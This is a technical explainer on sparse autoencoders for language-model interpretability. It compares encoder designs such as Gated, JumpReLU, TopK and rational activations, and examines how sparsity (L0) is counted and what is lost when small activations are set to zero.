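Gated SAEs came before JumpReLU SAEs and arrive at a similar encoder by another route. For each latent, they compute two pre-activations from the same direction w_i:

gate: g_i = w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_gate,i

magnitude: m_i = e^(r_i) · w_i · (x − b_dec) + b_mag,i

The latent outputs m_i if both numbers are positive, and zero otherwise. The factor e^(r_i) lets the magnitude have a different scale from the gate.

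The gate for latent i opens when w_i · (x − b_dec) exceeds −b_gate,i, and the magnitude at that point is b_mag,i − e^(r_i) · b_gate,i. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show in the Gated SAE paper that the encoder is therefore equivalent to JumpReLU with this value as its threshold. With r_i = 0, a gate bias of −3 and a magnitude bias of 0, the threshold is 3. If both biases are −3, the threshold is 0 and the latent behaves like an ordinary ReLU. A Gated encoder can exclude small activations only if training makes b_mag,i greater than e^(r_i) · b_gate,i.

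The training loss encourages this by applying the L1 penalty only to the positive gate pre-activations. The gate's on-off step passes no gradient back, so the penalty alone would push the gate biases down with nothing to counteract it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore add a second reconstruction task, in which a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs x directly from the gate pre-activations. Each training step then takes about 50% more compute.

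The gate value still shrinks, as an L1-trained latent's activation would, but the encoder doesn't pass its size to the output. In the example with a threshold of 3, a gate value of 0.01 corresponds to an activation of 3.01.

### TopK and BatchTopK

The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero. It has no learned threshold, and its loss is the squared error with no sparsity penalty. The smallest activation kept on a token is its k-th largest pre-activation, so the cut-off value varies from token to token.

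Suppose an SAE has six latents, and on some token their pre-activations are 10, 5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.001 and −2:

| Encoder | Activations | Strict L0 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 10, 5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.001, 0 | 5 |
| ReLU, biases lowered by 3 | 7, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| JumpReLU or Gated, θ = 3 | 10, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| TopK, k = 2 | 10, 5, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 |
| TopK, k = 5 | 10, 5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.001, 0 | 5 |
| TopK, k = 6, with a ReLU | 10, 5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.001, 0 | 5 |

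With k = 2, TopK gives the same result as a threshold of 3. With k = 5, it keeps the 0.001. In the last row, k exceeds the number of positive pre-activations. Gao and colleagues also apply a ReLU in their code, so a negative value in the top k becomes zero and strict L0 falls below k. They found that the ReLU made no visible difference to training, because the k largest values are almost always positive for reasonable choices of k.

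The appendix of *Priors in Time* (2025) treats TopK's limit of k latents as a constraint with its own multiplier on each input, which amounts to a penalty per active latent, set separately for each token. The penalty is high when a token has many strong features. If a token has only ten features and k = 32, the penalty has to fall until another 22 latents are worth using, whatever they respond to.

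These extra activations needn't be tiny. In the earlier worked example with 23 features present, if k were 45, interference values above about 3 would fill the other 22 places. TopK keeps these values at full size, whereas a ReLU encoder with a bias of −3 reduces them to an average of 0.28. The full-size values damage the reconstruction more, so there is more pressure during training to correct them.

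BatchTopK lets the number of active latents vary between tokens. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024), the encoder pools the pre-activations of all n tokens in a batch and keeps the n × k largest, so a token with a lot of content can use more than k latents and a simple one fewer. The same cut-off applies to every token in the batch, which *Priors in Time* describes as sharing one multiplier.

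With pooling after training, a token's activations would depend on which other tokens were in the batch. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda therefore find the smallest positive activation in each of several batches and use the average as a fixed threshold θ, which turns the SAE into a JumpReLU SAE. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of interpretability research, describes the same conversion. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains and applies a ReLU before the selection, so negative values never count as active.

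The converted encoder has one threshold for all latents, whereas JumpReLU learns one for each. If some latents receive more interference than others, a single threshold may be too low for those latents and too high for latents whose genuine activations are weak. The converted encoder's strict L0 also only approximates k, because the number of pre-activations above a fixed threshold depends on the text.

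### Penalties that fall harder on small activations

An encoder can also keep the ReLU and change the penalty, for example by penalizing the square root of each activation. The slope of √f is 1/(2√f), which is 5 at an activation of 0.01, 1 at 0.25 and 0.25 at 4. An L1 penalty has a slope of 1 at every positive activation, so with the same λ, the square-root penalty pushes an activation of 0.01 toward zero five times as strongly as L1 does, and an activation of 4 a quarter as strongly.

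For a single direction, this penalty also leaves a gap between zero and the smallest nonzero activation. With λ = 1, a projection below about 0.945 gives an activation of 0, and one just above it gives 0.63. A projection of 10 gives 9.92, compared with 9.5 under the L1 penalty. A ReLU encoder can't reproduce the gap because its output rises continuously from zero, so the penalty can only push the encoder toward weights and biases that put fewer pre-activations just above zero.

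In an informal experiment on the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, the median activation on a few tokens was 0.28 with an L1 penalty and 0.43 with a square-root penalty. The square-root SAEs generally needed fewer active latents for the same cross-entropy, but they did worse than the L1 SAEs at an L0 of around 15. Much of the improvement came from reconstructions closer in length to the original activations, as expected from reduced shrinkage. Taking the square root twice worked less well than taking it once.

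*Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders* tried a penalty even closer to a count, a smooth approximation of L0, on the residual stream at layer 1 of GPT-2 small. A constant controls how closely the approximation follows the sharp step from inactive to active. One of the resulting SAEs had an L0 of 13.76 and a squared error of 0.00078, compared with 14.60 and 0.0011 for an L1-trained reference.

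The comparison mixes two changes, because the new loss also penalised latents that almost never fire. The author later reported results for each change separately in a reply to a reader. Combining this second penalty with ordinary L1 gave a similar squared error but about twice the L0. Using the L0 approximation without the second penalty left half or more of the latents dead and made the error several times larger. So the L0 approximation seems to have lowered L0, but it needed something else to prevent dead latents. The new SAEs also had a much larger L1 sum than the reference, which is consistent with a weaker penalty on large activations.

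### Learning the shape of the activation function

The rational SAE of Yin and colleagues has neither a threshold nor a fixed rank. Its activation function is

f = C_out · max(0, P(t)/Q(t)), where t = π/C_in

P and Q are polynomials of degree 9 and 8, and C_in and C_out are scale factors. Q is constructed to never fall below 1, so the ratio never divides by a number near zero. All latents share the same curve, so it adds only 20 trainable parameters to the SAE. The ReLU starting point is P(t) = t and Q(t) = 1. A latent is active wherever P is positive.

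The learned function is a ratio of polynomials that rises steeply but continuously at the origin. It can still produce any small activation, but only from a narrow range of pre-activations. Suppose the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the pre-activation goes from 0 to 0.03. A positive activation below 0.1 then requires a pre-activation between 0 and 0.003, while ReLU produces one from any pre-activation between 0 and 0.1.

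The Pythia-160m SAE described earlier, whose squared error fell by about a third, had 4,096 latents and took its input from layer 8. Yin and colleagues held strict L0 nearly constant, so the improvement reflects better use of the same number of active latents. At the same layer and width, the relative gain grew from 25% at an L0 of about 40 to 63% at about 336. The new SAE matched the original's error with about half as many active latents.

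The degree of the polynomials hardly matters. In a test at an L0 of about 160, a cubic divided by a quadratic came within 1% of the larger version on every metric. The starting SAE matters more. For a widely used ReLU SAE on GPT-2 small with an L0 of 51, the squared error fell by only 3%, although the increase in cross-entropy shrank from 0.142 to 0.101. For a Gemma 2 2B SAE with an L0 of 1,272, the squared error fell by 69%. This is what one would expect if many of the active latents in dense ReLU SAEs have very small activations, but matching strict L0 before and after doesn't measure how large those activations were.

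### When the cut-off is close to zero

A threshold excludes only what lies below it. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, tested how well SAEs separate the meanings of words such as "space". Their SAEs had 24,576 latents and, by default, read layer 4 of GPT-2 small, whose activation vectors have 768 entries. They compared several activation functions:

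| Activation function | Strict L0 |
|---|---|
| ReLU | 531 |
| JumpReLU, fixed threshold 0.0001 | 829 |
| JumpReLU, fixed threshold 0.001 | 739 |
| JumpReLU, learned threshold starting at 0.0001 | 831 |
| JumpReLU, learned threshold starting at 0.001 | 729 |
| TopK, k = 768 | 760 |
| TopK, k = 384 | 383 |
| TopK, k = 192 | 190 |

JumpReLU with a jump of 0.0001 had the highest L0 in the comparison, higher even than the number of entries in the activation vector. A jump that small makes JumpReLU almost indistinguishable from ReLU, so it can't do much to limit the count, but it doesn't explain why JumpReLU was denser than ReLU. That difference must come from training. The comparison didn't match the SAEs for sparsity, so it isn't evidence that JumpReLU is generally less sparse.

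Raising the fixed jump from 0.0001 to 0.001 lowered L0 by 90. The SAEs were trained separately, so their other activations may differ too, and the drop may not equal the number of activations per token between the two values.

Minegishi and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.001 because they took it to be the usual one in earlier work. *Jumping Ahead* uses 0.001 as the threshold's initial value in training, for inputs with a typical length of 1. For inputs with a length of 50, the same threshold would be 50 times smaller relative to the input, so a threshold's value means little without the scale of the inputs.

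TopK fails in a different way when k is very large. In *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) trained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs on layers 6, 7 and 8 of GPT-2, with 12,288 latents, 16 times the dimension of the activation vector. At layer 6, TopK with k = 4,096 had a strict L0 of only 2,971. On a typical token, far fewer than k pre-activations were positive, so the encoder kept all of them, including any just above zero.

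Doubling k to 8,192 gave an L0 of 2,950. At that setting, TopK and BatchTopK had the same L0 and squared error, to every published digit, at all three layers. This would be expected if neither selection rule ever removed any activations, so that both SAEs were in effect ReLU SAEs with no sparsity penalty.

Raising k from 1,024 to 4,096 added almost 2,000 active latents per token but did not improve the reconstruction. The normalised squared error at layer 6 was 0.000174 with k = 1,024 and 0.000182 with k = 4,096. Nobody would normally choose such large values of k for a sparse code, since 768 independent directions are enough to reconstruct a vector with 768 entries exactly.

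For k from 32 to 512, the average L0 of the TopK SAEs at layer 6 stayed within 0.2 of k, so the limit of k applied on nearly every token. But the average at k = 128 was 127.82, so a few tokens must have had fewer than 128 positive pre-activations. On those tokens, even a moderately sparse TopK encoder keeps every positive value, however small.

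## Counting above a tolerance or by share of the reconstruction

An evaluator can also leave the encoder alone and change the counting rule. Tolerance L0 ignores activations below a chosen size, while a share count is the smallest number of latents that account for most of the reconstruction. Both work on any trained SAE, whatever its activation function, but the evaluator has to decide how small is negligible.

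### Tolerance L0

The definition adds one number to strict L0:

tolerance L0(τ) = E[#{i : f_i(x) > τ}]

The evaluator chooses the tolerance τ. At τ = 0 the formula gives strict L0, and raising τ can only lower the count.

A tolerance τ is easy to confuse with the threshold θ in a JumpReLU encoder. The values 0.0001 and 0.001 that Minegishi and colleagues compared are thresholds, so anything below them never reaches the decoder. An activation below a tolerance still adds to the reconstruction, but the evaluator doesn't count it. If every threshold in a JumpReLU SAE is above τ, its tolerance L0 and strict L0 are the same.

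Signal-processing researchers used this kind of count long before SAEs. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, examined fifteen measures and considered strict L0 unsuited to most practical data because it counts an infinitesimal value the same as a large one. They called it "completely inappropriate" for noisy data. They also had reservations about the tolerance version, since its result is only meaningful if the cut-off is well chosen.

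Reporting the count at several tolerances makes the choice of tolerance less important. If an SAE has a tolerance L0 of 90 at τ = 0.01 and 40 at τ = 0.1, 50 activations per token lie between those values. The full curve of tolerance L0 against τ contains the same information as a histogram of activation sizes. The published averages for ReLU SAEs lack this information.

The tolerance can differ between latents. An evaluator could set τ_i to a tenth of the largest activation that latent i reaches on a big sample of text. A latent that peaks at 50 would then need an activation above 5 to count, and one that peaks at 1 would need an activation above 0.1. This suits latents with different ranges, but a latent that responds only to interference would have a low peak, and therefore a low tolerance that its activations could easily exceed. The peak also tends to rise with the size of the sample,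 which raises the tolerance.

Another variant sets the tolerance relative to the largest activation on the same token. At 5%, the tolerance is 0.3 for a token whose largest activation is 6. If the largest activation is 100, the tolerance is 5, and latents with activations of 3 and 2 no longer count, even if they represent real concepts.

None of these variants is standard in SAE research. Yin and colleagues (2026) still counted every latent with a nonzero activation, and in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) called a latent active whenever its activation was above zero.

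### Rescaling a latent

A tolerance on raw activations has a serious flaw, because the size of an activation is partly arbitrary. For example, a latent in a ReLU SAE might have a decoder direction of length 1 and an activation of 0.5 on some token. Dividing its encoder weights and bias by 10 and multiplying its decoder direction by 10 reduces the activation to 0.05, but the latent still contributes 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the reconstruction.

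The same holds on every other token, because ReLU(z/10) = ReLU(z)/10. The reconstruction, its fidelity and strict L0 are unchanged. But with τ = 0.1, the latent no longer counts on the token where it counted before. Rescaling every latent this way by a large enough factor would bring tolerance L0 arbitrarily close to zero without making the SAE any sparser. Training an SAE to minimise this count would therefore favour scaling down the encoder and lengthening the decoder directions.

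JumpReLU SAEs allow the same rescaling if the latent's threshold is also divided by 10. In a TopK SAE, rescaling one latent would change its rank among the pre-activations and could change which latents the encoder keeps, so rescaling is harmless only if all latents are scaled by the same factor.

Yin and colleagues report that the decoder directions in SAEBench's ReLU SAEs for Pythia-160m have lengths between 0.45 and 0.74. A tolerance of 0.1 on the raw activations would therefore exclude contributions shorter than 0.045 for the latents with the shortest directions and shorter than 0.074 for those with the longest. Before fine-tuning these SAEs, Yin and colleagues rescaled every direction to length 1 and adjusted the encoder to match. When they skipped this for one SAE, the first training step reset its directions to length 1, and the squared error rose from 0.058 to 0.168.

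The repair is to apply the tolerance to the length of each latent's contribution:

a_i = f_i ‖d_i‖

Rescaling changes the two factors in opposite directions, so their product does not change. Anthropic's tanh penalty uses the same product. A tolerance set as a fraction of each latent's own peak is also unaffected by rescaling, because the peak scales with the activation. Rescaling does affect a tolerance relative to the token's largest activation, unless the tolerance uses a_i in place of f_i.

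Hurley and Rickard list six properties that a sparsity measure should have. One is scale invariance, which means that multiplying all the coefficients by the same constant doesn't change the result. Strict L0 has this property, but counting activations above a fixed tolerance doesn't. SAEs require a stronger version, because each latent can be rescaled by its own constant.

### Normalising the inputs

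The contribution a_i is a length in the same units as the activation vector x. If one layer's activation vectors are 50 times as long as another's, a tolerance of 0.1 is one-fiftieth as large relative to the vectors in the first layer as in the second. Evaluators therefore need to put the inputs on a common scale before choosing τ.

Gao and colleagues subtract the average of each input's entries and then scale the input to length 1. At this scale, τ = 0.01 excludes contributions shorter than 1% of the input's length. Anthropic's convention gives inputs with n entries an average length of √n, so the equivalent tolerance for n = 2,304 is 0.48.

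Scaling each input separately can also give a different count from scaling the whole dataset by one factor. With one factor, the same absolute cut-off applies to every token's latents, so if a token's activation vector is half the typical length, its latents must be twice as large relative to their input to be counted.

If most of the length of x comes from a constant offset shared by all tokens, the decoder bias b_dec can reconstruct that offset, and the latents only need to reconstruct the rest. Their contributions then look small relative to x even when they explain nearly all the variation between tokens. Dividing by the typical distance of x from the mean activation, instead of by the length of x, avoids this problem and matches the denominator in the fraction of variance unexplained.

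*Beyond a Bag of Features* uses a near-zero band that has the scale problem. Bolik and colleagues wanted to distinguish latents that are inactive because they barely match the input from latents that the input pushes strongly negative. For SAEs with no learned threshold, they treat pre-activations between −0.1 and 0.1 as near zero, which they call a pragmatic choice. They justify the band by the angle between the encoder direction and the input, but the pre-activation also depends on the input's length. With an encoder direction of length 1 and no bias, a pre-activation of 0.1 corresponds to a cosine of 0.1 if the input has length 1, but 0.005 if it has length 20. Bolik and colleagues acknowledge this scale factor, and they use the band only to classify inactive latents, so it doesn't affect L0.

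### Share counts

A share count requires the counted latents to supply a set share of the reconstruction, instead of applying a cut-off on size. For each token, the evaluator ranks the latents by a_i from largest to smallest and finds the smallest m for which the top m latents reach a share s, such as 99%. The share count is the average of m over tokens.

The share can refer to three different quantities. With a_(1) for the largest contribution, a_(2) for the next and so on, the conditions are:

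summed activation: a_(1) + … + a_(m) ≥ s (a_(1) + a_(2) + …)

squared norm: a_(1)² + … + a_(m)² ≥ s (a_(1)² + a_(2)² + …)

error left: ‖sum of the dropped vectors f_i d_i‖² ≤ (1 − s) ‖sum of all vectors f_i d_i‖²

Rescaling a latent or multiplying every contribution by a constant changes none of these. They also fit an intuition that Hurley and Rickard start from, that a representation is sparse if a few coefficients hold most of its energy.

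The sums leave out b_dec, and the target is the SAE's own output, not the original activation. An SAE that uses a single latent on every token has a share count of 1 however badly it reconstructs x, so a low share count means only that the SAE's output is concentrated in a few latents.

*ReLU² Wins* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses a closely related method on the ordinary neurons inside language models, to find which ones a computer could skip to save time. The output of a model's feed-forward layer is a sum of one vector per neuron, just as an SAE's reconstruction is a sum of one vector per latent. LLaMA-2 7B, an open model from Meta, uses a smooth activation function that doesn't output exact zeros for negative inputs, so counting its nonzero neurons would be of very little use for this.

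They count neurons above a tolerance ε, which they set from an error target. They measure each neuron by the length of its output vector, the equivalent of f_i‖d_i‖. For a given ε, they sum the output vectors shorter than ε and divide the length of the sum by the length of the layer's full output. They choose a limit for the average of this ratio, then use a binary search over several quantiles of the output lengths to find the largest ε that stays within the limit.

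With a limit of 0.2, Zhang and colleagues could drop about 70% of neurons in LLaMA-2 7B. In models that do use ReLU, they found considerably more negligible neurons than neurons at exactly zero, so strict and tolerance counts also differ outside SAEs.

*Sparsing Law* (2024) uses the same error measure and searches for a separate cut-off in each layer. *Dynamic Activation Pitfalls in LLaMA Models* (2024) uses a working limit of 0.2. Because the ratio compares lengths, 0.2 corresponds to 4% of the squared length, or a share of 96% by the error-left rule. A share of 99% is stricter, since it corresponds to a ratio of 0.1.

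### One token under every rule

Suppose two SAEs produce the following codes for the same token, and all the decoder directions involved have length 1 and are at right angles to each other:

- Code A has activations of 6, 3 and 2, and forty of 0.05.
- Code B has activations of 6, 3 and 2, and nine of 0.6.

| Counting rule | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict L0 | 43 | 12 |
| Tolerance L0, τ = 0.1 | 3 | 12 |
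| Tolerance L0, τ = 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Above 5% of the largest activation | 3 | 12 |
| 95% of summed activation | 30 | 11 |
| 99% of summed activation | 41 | 12 |
| 99% of squared norm | 3 | 11 |
| 99.9% of squared norm | 24 | 12 |

By strict L0, code A is more than three times as dense as code B. With a tolerance of 0.1, A is only a quarter as dense as B, with 3 activations counted in A and 12 in B. These counts are the same for any tolerance from 0.05 up to just below 0.6. From 0.6 up to just below 2, the two codes have equal counts.

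The share counts disagree because squaring reduces the small activations' share of the total. Code A's activations add up to 13, of which the forty small ones contribute 2, or 15%. Reaching 95% requires a total of 12.35. The three large activations contribute 11, so it takes another 27 small ones to add the remaining 1.35. The squares add up to 49.1, of which the forty small ones contribute only 0.1, or 0.2%, so the three large latents alone exceed 99%.

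In code B, the nine smaller activations hold 6% of the squared norm, so reaching 99% takes eight of them as well as the three large ones. At 99.9%, code A needs 21 of its small latents and becomes the denser code again. A published share count therefore means little unless the paper also states which share it used and what quantity the share is of.

With a limit of 0.2, the method of Zhang and colleagues would count 3 latents for code A and 12 for code B on this one token. Dropping A's forty small latents leaves a ratio of 0.05, which is within the limit, but dropping B's nine leaves 0.25, which is over it. A single cut-off can't remove only some of the nine because they are all the same size. A share count of 96% can remove some and keep the rest, which gives 7 for code B.

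Another way to avoid choosing a cut-off is to divide the square of the sum by the sum of the squares:

effective count = (a_1 + a_2 + …)² / (a_1² + a_2² + …)

If k activations are equal and the rest are zero, the formula gives exactly k. If the nonzero activations are unequal, it gives a smaller number than strict L0. The effective count is 169/49.1, or 3.4, for code A and 5.1 for code B.

Gao and colleagues apply this ratio to the effects of latents on the model's output, not to the latents active on a token. They remove one latent at a time from GPT-2 small and use the ratio to measure what fraction of the possible next tokens is affected. The effective fraction was 10–14% for latents and about 60% for single entries of the residual stream. Random effects would give about 64%.

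Hurley and Rickard recommend the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality. It is the only one of their fifteen measures with all six properties they want. The index is 0 when all the coefficients are equal and approaches 1 when only one is nonzero. For SAEs with 16,384 latents, code A has a Gini index of 0.99945 and code B has 0.99961.

The Gini index ranks code B as sparser, contrary to the effective count, because it depends on activations rather than their squares, like the share of summed activation, and A has a long tail of forty small latents. Its values are also awkward to interpret, because thousands of zeros push both almost to 1. The index has the right formal properties, but they don't determine how much a small activation should matter.

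Researchers usually judge SAEs by squared error, so the squared-norm and error-left rules fit the rest of the evaluation best. The two rules agree exactly when the directions are at right angles, as they are in this example but not in a real SAE.

### Overlapping directions

The squared length of a sum of two vectors u and v is

‖u + v‖² = ‖u‖² + ‖v‖² + 2 u · v

The last term is zero only when the vectors are at right angles. If both have length 1 and point the same way, the squared length of their sum is 4, while their individual squared lengths add up to 2. If they point in opposite directions, their sum has length zero. With many latents, every pair adds a term like this. In an SAE with more latents than dimensions, some directions must overlap.

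Suppose the forty small latents in code A all have the same direction, still at right angles to the three large ones. Their sum now has length 40 × 0.05 = 2, the same as the contribution of the third-largest latent. The squared length of the reconstruction becomes 49 + 4 = 53, and dropping all forty loses 4/53 of it, or 7.5%. The squares of their individual lengths still add up to 0.1, so the squared-norm rule still gives a share count of 3. The error-left rule at 99% gives 29, because the evaluator can drop only 14 of the forty without the error exceeding 1%.

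An SAE with forty latents in an identical direction would be unusual, but smaller overlaps also matter. If each pair among the forty has a cosine of c, the squared length of their sum is 0.1 + 3.9c. At c = 0.1, this is 0.49, nearly five times the sum of their squared lengths. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of small latents, so overlaps that all have the same sign have an especially large effect on a long tail of weak activations.

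False positives from random interference have a slight tendency of this kind, because their directions all point partly along x. In the earlier example with a bias of −3, the cosine between a false positive's direction and x is about 0.07. The average cosine between two such directions is therefore about 0.07², or 0.005, so the squares of their contributions very nearly add up. Latents for closely related concepts are a bigger concern, because they can overlap far more and tend to fire together.

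Overlap also means that removing the smallest contributions first is not always the best order. Suppose one latent contributes a vector of length 5 and another contributes a vector of length 4 in the opposite direction, for a net contribution of length 1. Dropping only the shorter vector leaves an error of length 4, whereas dropping both leaves an error of length 1, so the error can fall as more latents are removed. Finding the smallest set that meets an error target would mean comparing a huge number of combinations. A practical share count therefore ranks latents by the size of their contributions, even though a smaller set might meet the target.

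### Not counting a latent versus removing it

Using a tolerance to compute L0 changes only the reported count, and the decoder still receives every activation. Suppose code A reconstructs an activation vector perfectly with all 43 latents. An evaluator who reports "three latents, zero error" is combining the count for the three large latents with the error for all 43. With only the three large latents, the error is 0.2% of the vector's squared length if the forty small directions are at right angles to each other, and 7.5% if they are identical.

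On a frontier plot, a lower count is fair only if the fidelity comes from a reconstruction without the uncounted latents:

x̂_τ = b_dec + the sum of f_i d_i over latents with a_i > τ

In test-time thresholding, the evaluator computes squared error from the reconstruction x̂_τ or inserts x̂_τ into the language model and measures the rise in cross-entropy. The equivalent for a share count is to decode from only the top m latents on each token.

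JumpReLU SAEs set small values to zero before decoding, so their measured fidelity already reflects any loss from removing those values. Counting only a ReLU SAE's activations above a tolerance, while measuring its fidelity with all of them, would give it an unfair advantage because the uncounted activations still contribute to its reconstruction.

The cost depends on more than the size of what goes missing. Write v for the sum of the dropped vectors. The new squared error is

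‖x − x̂_τ‖² = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖v‖² + 2 v · (x − x̂)

The last term measures whether the dropped latents point towards the part of x that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If they do, removing them raises the squared error by more than their squared length. If they point away from it, removing them can lower the error.

For ReLU SAEs trained with an L1 penalty, the term is probably positive, because d_i · (x − x̂) averages λ/2 over the tokens where latent i fires, once the encoder biases have settled. If that average also holds for the latent's weak activations, removing one of size f raises the squared error by about f² + λf. With λ = 1 and f = 0.05, that is 0.0025 + 0.05, or about 20 times f² alone. But weak activations may well be less useful than strong ones, in which case this estimate is too high. Finding the actual increase requires measuring it on the SAE itself.

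Gao and colleagues have plotted the fair combination of L0 and error for trained SAEs, although they don't describe it as a different way of counting. After training, they replaced the activation function with a JumpReLU with a fixed threshold and measured L0 and squared error at different thresholds. For an SAE trained with ReLU, each L0 on that curve equals the original SAE's tolerance L0 with τ set to the new threshold, and each error comes from a reconstruction without the uncounted latents.

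A count is still useful as a description even if the uncounted latents aren't removed. It can tell someone who reads the active latents to understand a token how many are worth reading. For code A, a share count of 3 is a good answer if the directions don't overlap. That count describes the reader's effort and doesn't measure how well three latents would do on their own.

Near-zero activations can also distort comparisons between sets of active latents. Bolik and colleagues measure the similarity of two words by Jaccard similarity, the number of latents active for both words divided by the number active for either. Suppose two words produce codes like A that share the three large latents but none of the forty small ones. Their similarity is 3/83, or about 4%, if every nonzero activation counts, and 100% if only activations above 0.1 count.

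Most of the SAEs in *Beyond a Bag of Features* have built-in thresholds, which should keep out the tiniest activations. Even so, Bolik and colleagues found that adding a single adjective to a noun often switched off a large share of the noun's active latents, with typical losses of 20–60% across one to five adjectives. Their main example was an SAE on Gemma 3 270M. There, about 80% of the lost latents that had been active at an earlier layer had a pre-activation on the noun within one threshold of zero, and only a few were strongly negative. The set of active latents leaves out a lost latent whether it missed its threshold narrowly or by a wide margin.

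### When the activations change scale

A fixed cut-off can also give different counts for the same SAE on two versions of a model. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B for five generations on text written by the previous generation. They compared each generation with a control trained on the same amount of real text. For the Pythia models, when the original SAEs stayed fixed, the gap in L0 between the models trained on generated text and their controls grew with each generation, for every dictionary size and SAE design they tested.

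They give a simple calculation to show how scale alone could contribute. Suppose a component z of the activation follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V, and counts as active when its absolute value exceeds τ. The probability of this is

P(|z| > τ) = 2Φ(−τ/√V)

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard normal distribution below t. A larger variance V brings −τ/√V closer to zero and raises the probability. In their model, each generation adds the same amount of variance to every component. With τ = 3 and an initial variance of 1, a component is active 0.27% of the time. If each generation adds 0.1, the variance after five generations is 1.5 and the component is active 1.4% of the time, about five times as often.

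The components in this calculation are principal components, not SAE latents. Gupte and colleagues note that adding equal variance in every direction leaves the best linear dictionary unchanged, so it can't by itself explain why fine-tuning the SAEs greatly reduced the gap in L0.

Strict L0 has the same weakness, because an encoder's bias or threshold is also a fixed cut-off. In the earlier example with 16,384 latents and a bias of −3, raising the interference variance from 1 to 1.5 would increase false positives from 22 to about 117 per token. A TopK encoder would still keep k latents, although it might keep different ones.

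Rescaling each model's inputs to the same typical length before encoding removes uniform differences in scale. It doesn't correct for variance added equally to all components, which enlarges weak components proportionally more than strong ones. Counting by share of the reconstruction doesn't fully solve this either, because the extra activations are included in the totals used to calculate the shares.

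### A smoothed count that missed almost every active latent

Yin and colleagues trained their Rational SAEs, which use a ratio of polynomials as the activation function, towards a particular L0. To do this, they replaced the count's sharp step from 0 to 1 with a smooth curve, so that each latent adds a fraction to the count. The resulting count was sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

Their first smoothed count applies a logistic curve with a width of 0.001 to the value of the rational function before negative outputs are set to zero. A latent at exactly zero adds 0.5 to this count, and one at −0.001 still adds 0.27, though both are inactive. For SAEs that start from a JumpReLU or TopK design, the learned function stays very close to zero over a wide range of pre-activations on the inactive side. Many inactive latents therefore each added a fraction, and the smoothed count was between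 190 and 209 when the true L0 was 160. Early in training, this made the SAEs too sparse.

For these SAEs, Yin and colleagues instead counted latents whose pre-activation was above the point where the polynomial in the numerator first rises through zero, again using a smooth curve in place of the step. This works as long as the function is positive only above that point.

In one run, the polynomial became positive again at strongly negative pre-activations, where the smoothed count was close to zero. Almost every latent was active, yet the count matched its target. Yin and colleagues fixed this by adding a penalty on any positive activation whose pre-activation lies clearly below the crossing point.

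An evaluator who used the same pre-activation rule would have missed the problem too. Both strict L0 and tolerance L0 avoid it if the evaluator applies them to the activations that the decoder receives. Yin and colleagues did this in their final evaluation, counting exactly nonzero latents over about four million tokens.

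## What is lost when small activations are set to zero

In a direct test on a small language model, setting small activations to zero made the model's predictions slightly worse, so these activations are not only noise. Weak activations are harder to interpret than strong ones, but many still respond to the right concept. In artificial data with known features, sparser SAEs make fewer false detections but miss more real features.

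### Thresholding an SAE on Pythia-70M

The test comes from *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, the informal 2024 post that also tried the square-root penalty. The test used L1-trained SAEs on the residual stream at layer 3 of Pythia-70M-deduped, a version of Pythia-70M trained on text without duplicates. Each SAE had four times as many latents as the activation vector has entries.

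The experimenters had noticed that if 20 latents were active on a token, about the top five made sense and the other 15 made progressively less sense. One latent fired most strongly on apostrophes, but many of its weak activations were on unrelated tokens. The experimenters wanted to know whether the model's predictions depended on these weak activations or whether the SAE was fitting noise.

They tried four ways of choosing what to set to zero:

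- the k smallest activations on each token
- activations below a percentage of the latent's maximum, such as 10%
- the lowest percentiles of each latent's activations, such as the bottom 10%
- activations below one global threshold, such as 0.1, for all latents

The global threshold worked best, even though some latents' activations were ten times as large as others' on average and the percentage and percentile rules adjust for such differences. A likely reason is that the global threshold removes the smallest contributions to the reconstruction, at least when all decoder directions have the same length. The other two rules can remove a larger contribution from one latent while keeping a smaller one from another.

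Halving L0 with a global threshold raised cross-entropy by about 0.08, which means the geometric mean probability given to the correct next token fell by about 8%. Squared error also rose, so the experimenters concluded that small activations matter for both measures. A rise in squared error alone would have supported the idea that small activations model noise that doesn't matter for the model's output. The experimenters saw the same pattern in SAEs trained with different L1 coefficients.

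However, halving L0 removes far more than near-zero activations. The threshold has to be near the median activation of the active latents, which is about 0.28 judging by the few tokens mentioned earlier. The 0.08 therefore doesn't estimate the effect of removing activations of 0.001, which is probably much smaller.

The post originally equated a global threshold with a constant change to the encoder bias. A reader pointed out in the comments that lowering the bias also shrinks the activations that remain, while a threshold leaves them unchanged. The author agreed and corrected the post.

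The other problem was the high baseline cross-entropy. Cross-entropy was at least 5.0 everywhere, although a one-layer model reaches about 4.3 on short sequences. The author explained that Pythia-70M-deduped predicts poorly when a text starts mid-document, as most of the evaluation texts did. The SAEs were also trained on the Pile, a large text collection, but evaluated on OpenWebText. Repeating the evaluation on the Pile gave lower cross-entropy and similar results, except at low L0. The author then replaced every graph except the one comparing the four removal rules, and that graph also came from a different SAE. The finding that a global threshold works best is therefore less certain than the finding that removal worsens predictions.

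### Shrinkage as an alternative explanation

In an L1-trained SAE, false positives partly offset shrinkage, so removing small activations could hurt predictions even if every one of them was a mistake. A worse reconstruction therefore doesn't prove that the removed activations carried information. Rescaling the thresholded reconstruction to its length before thresholding and measuring cross-entropy again could help check this, but the post doesn't report such a test.

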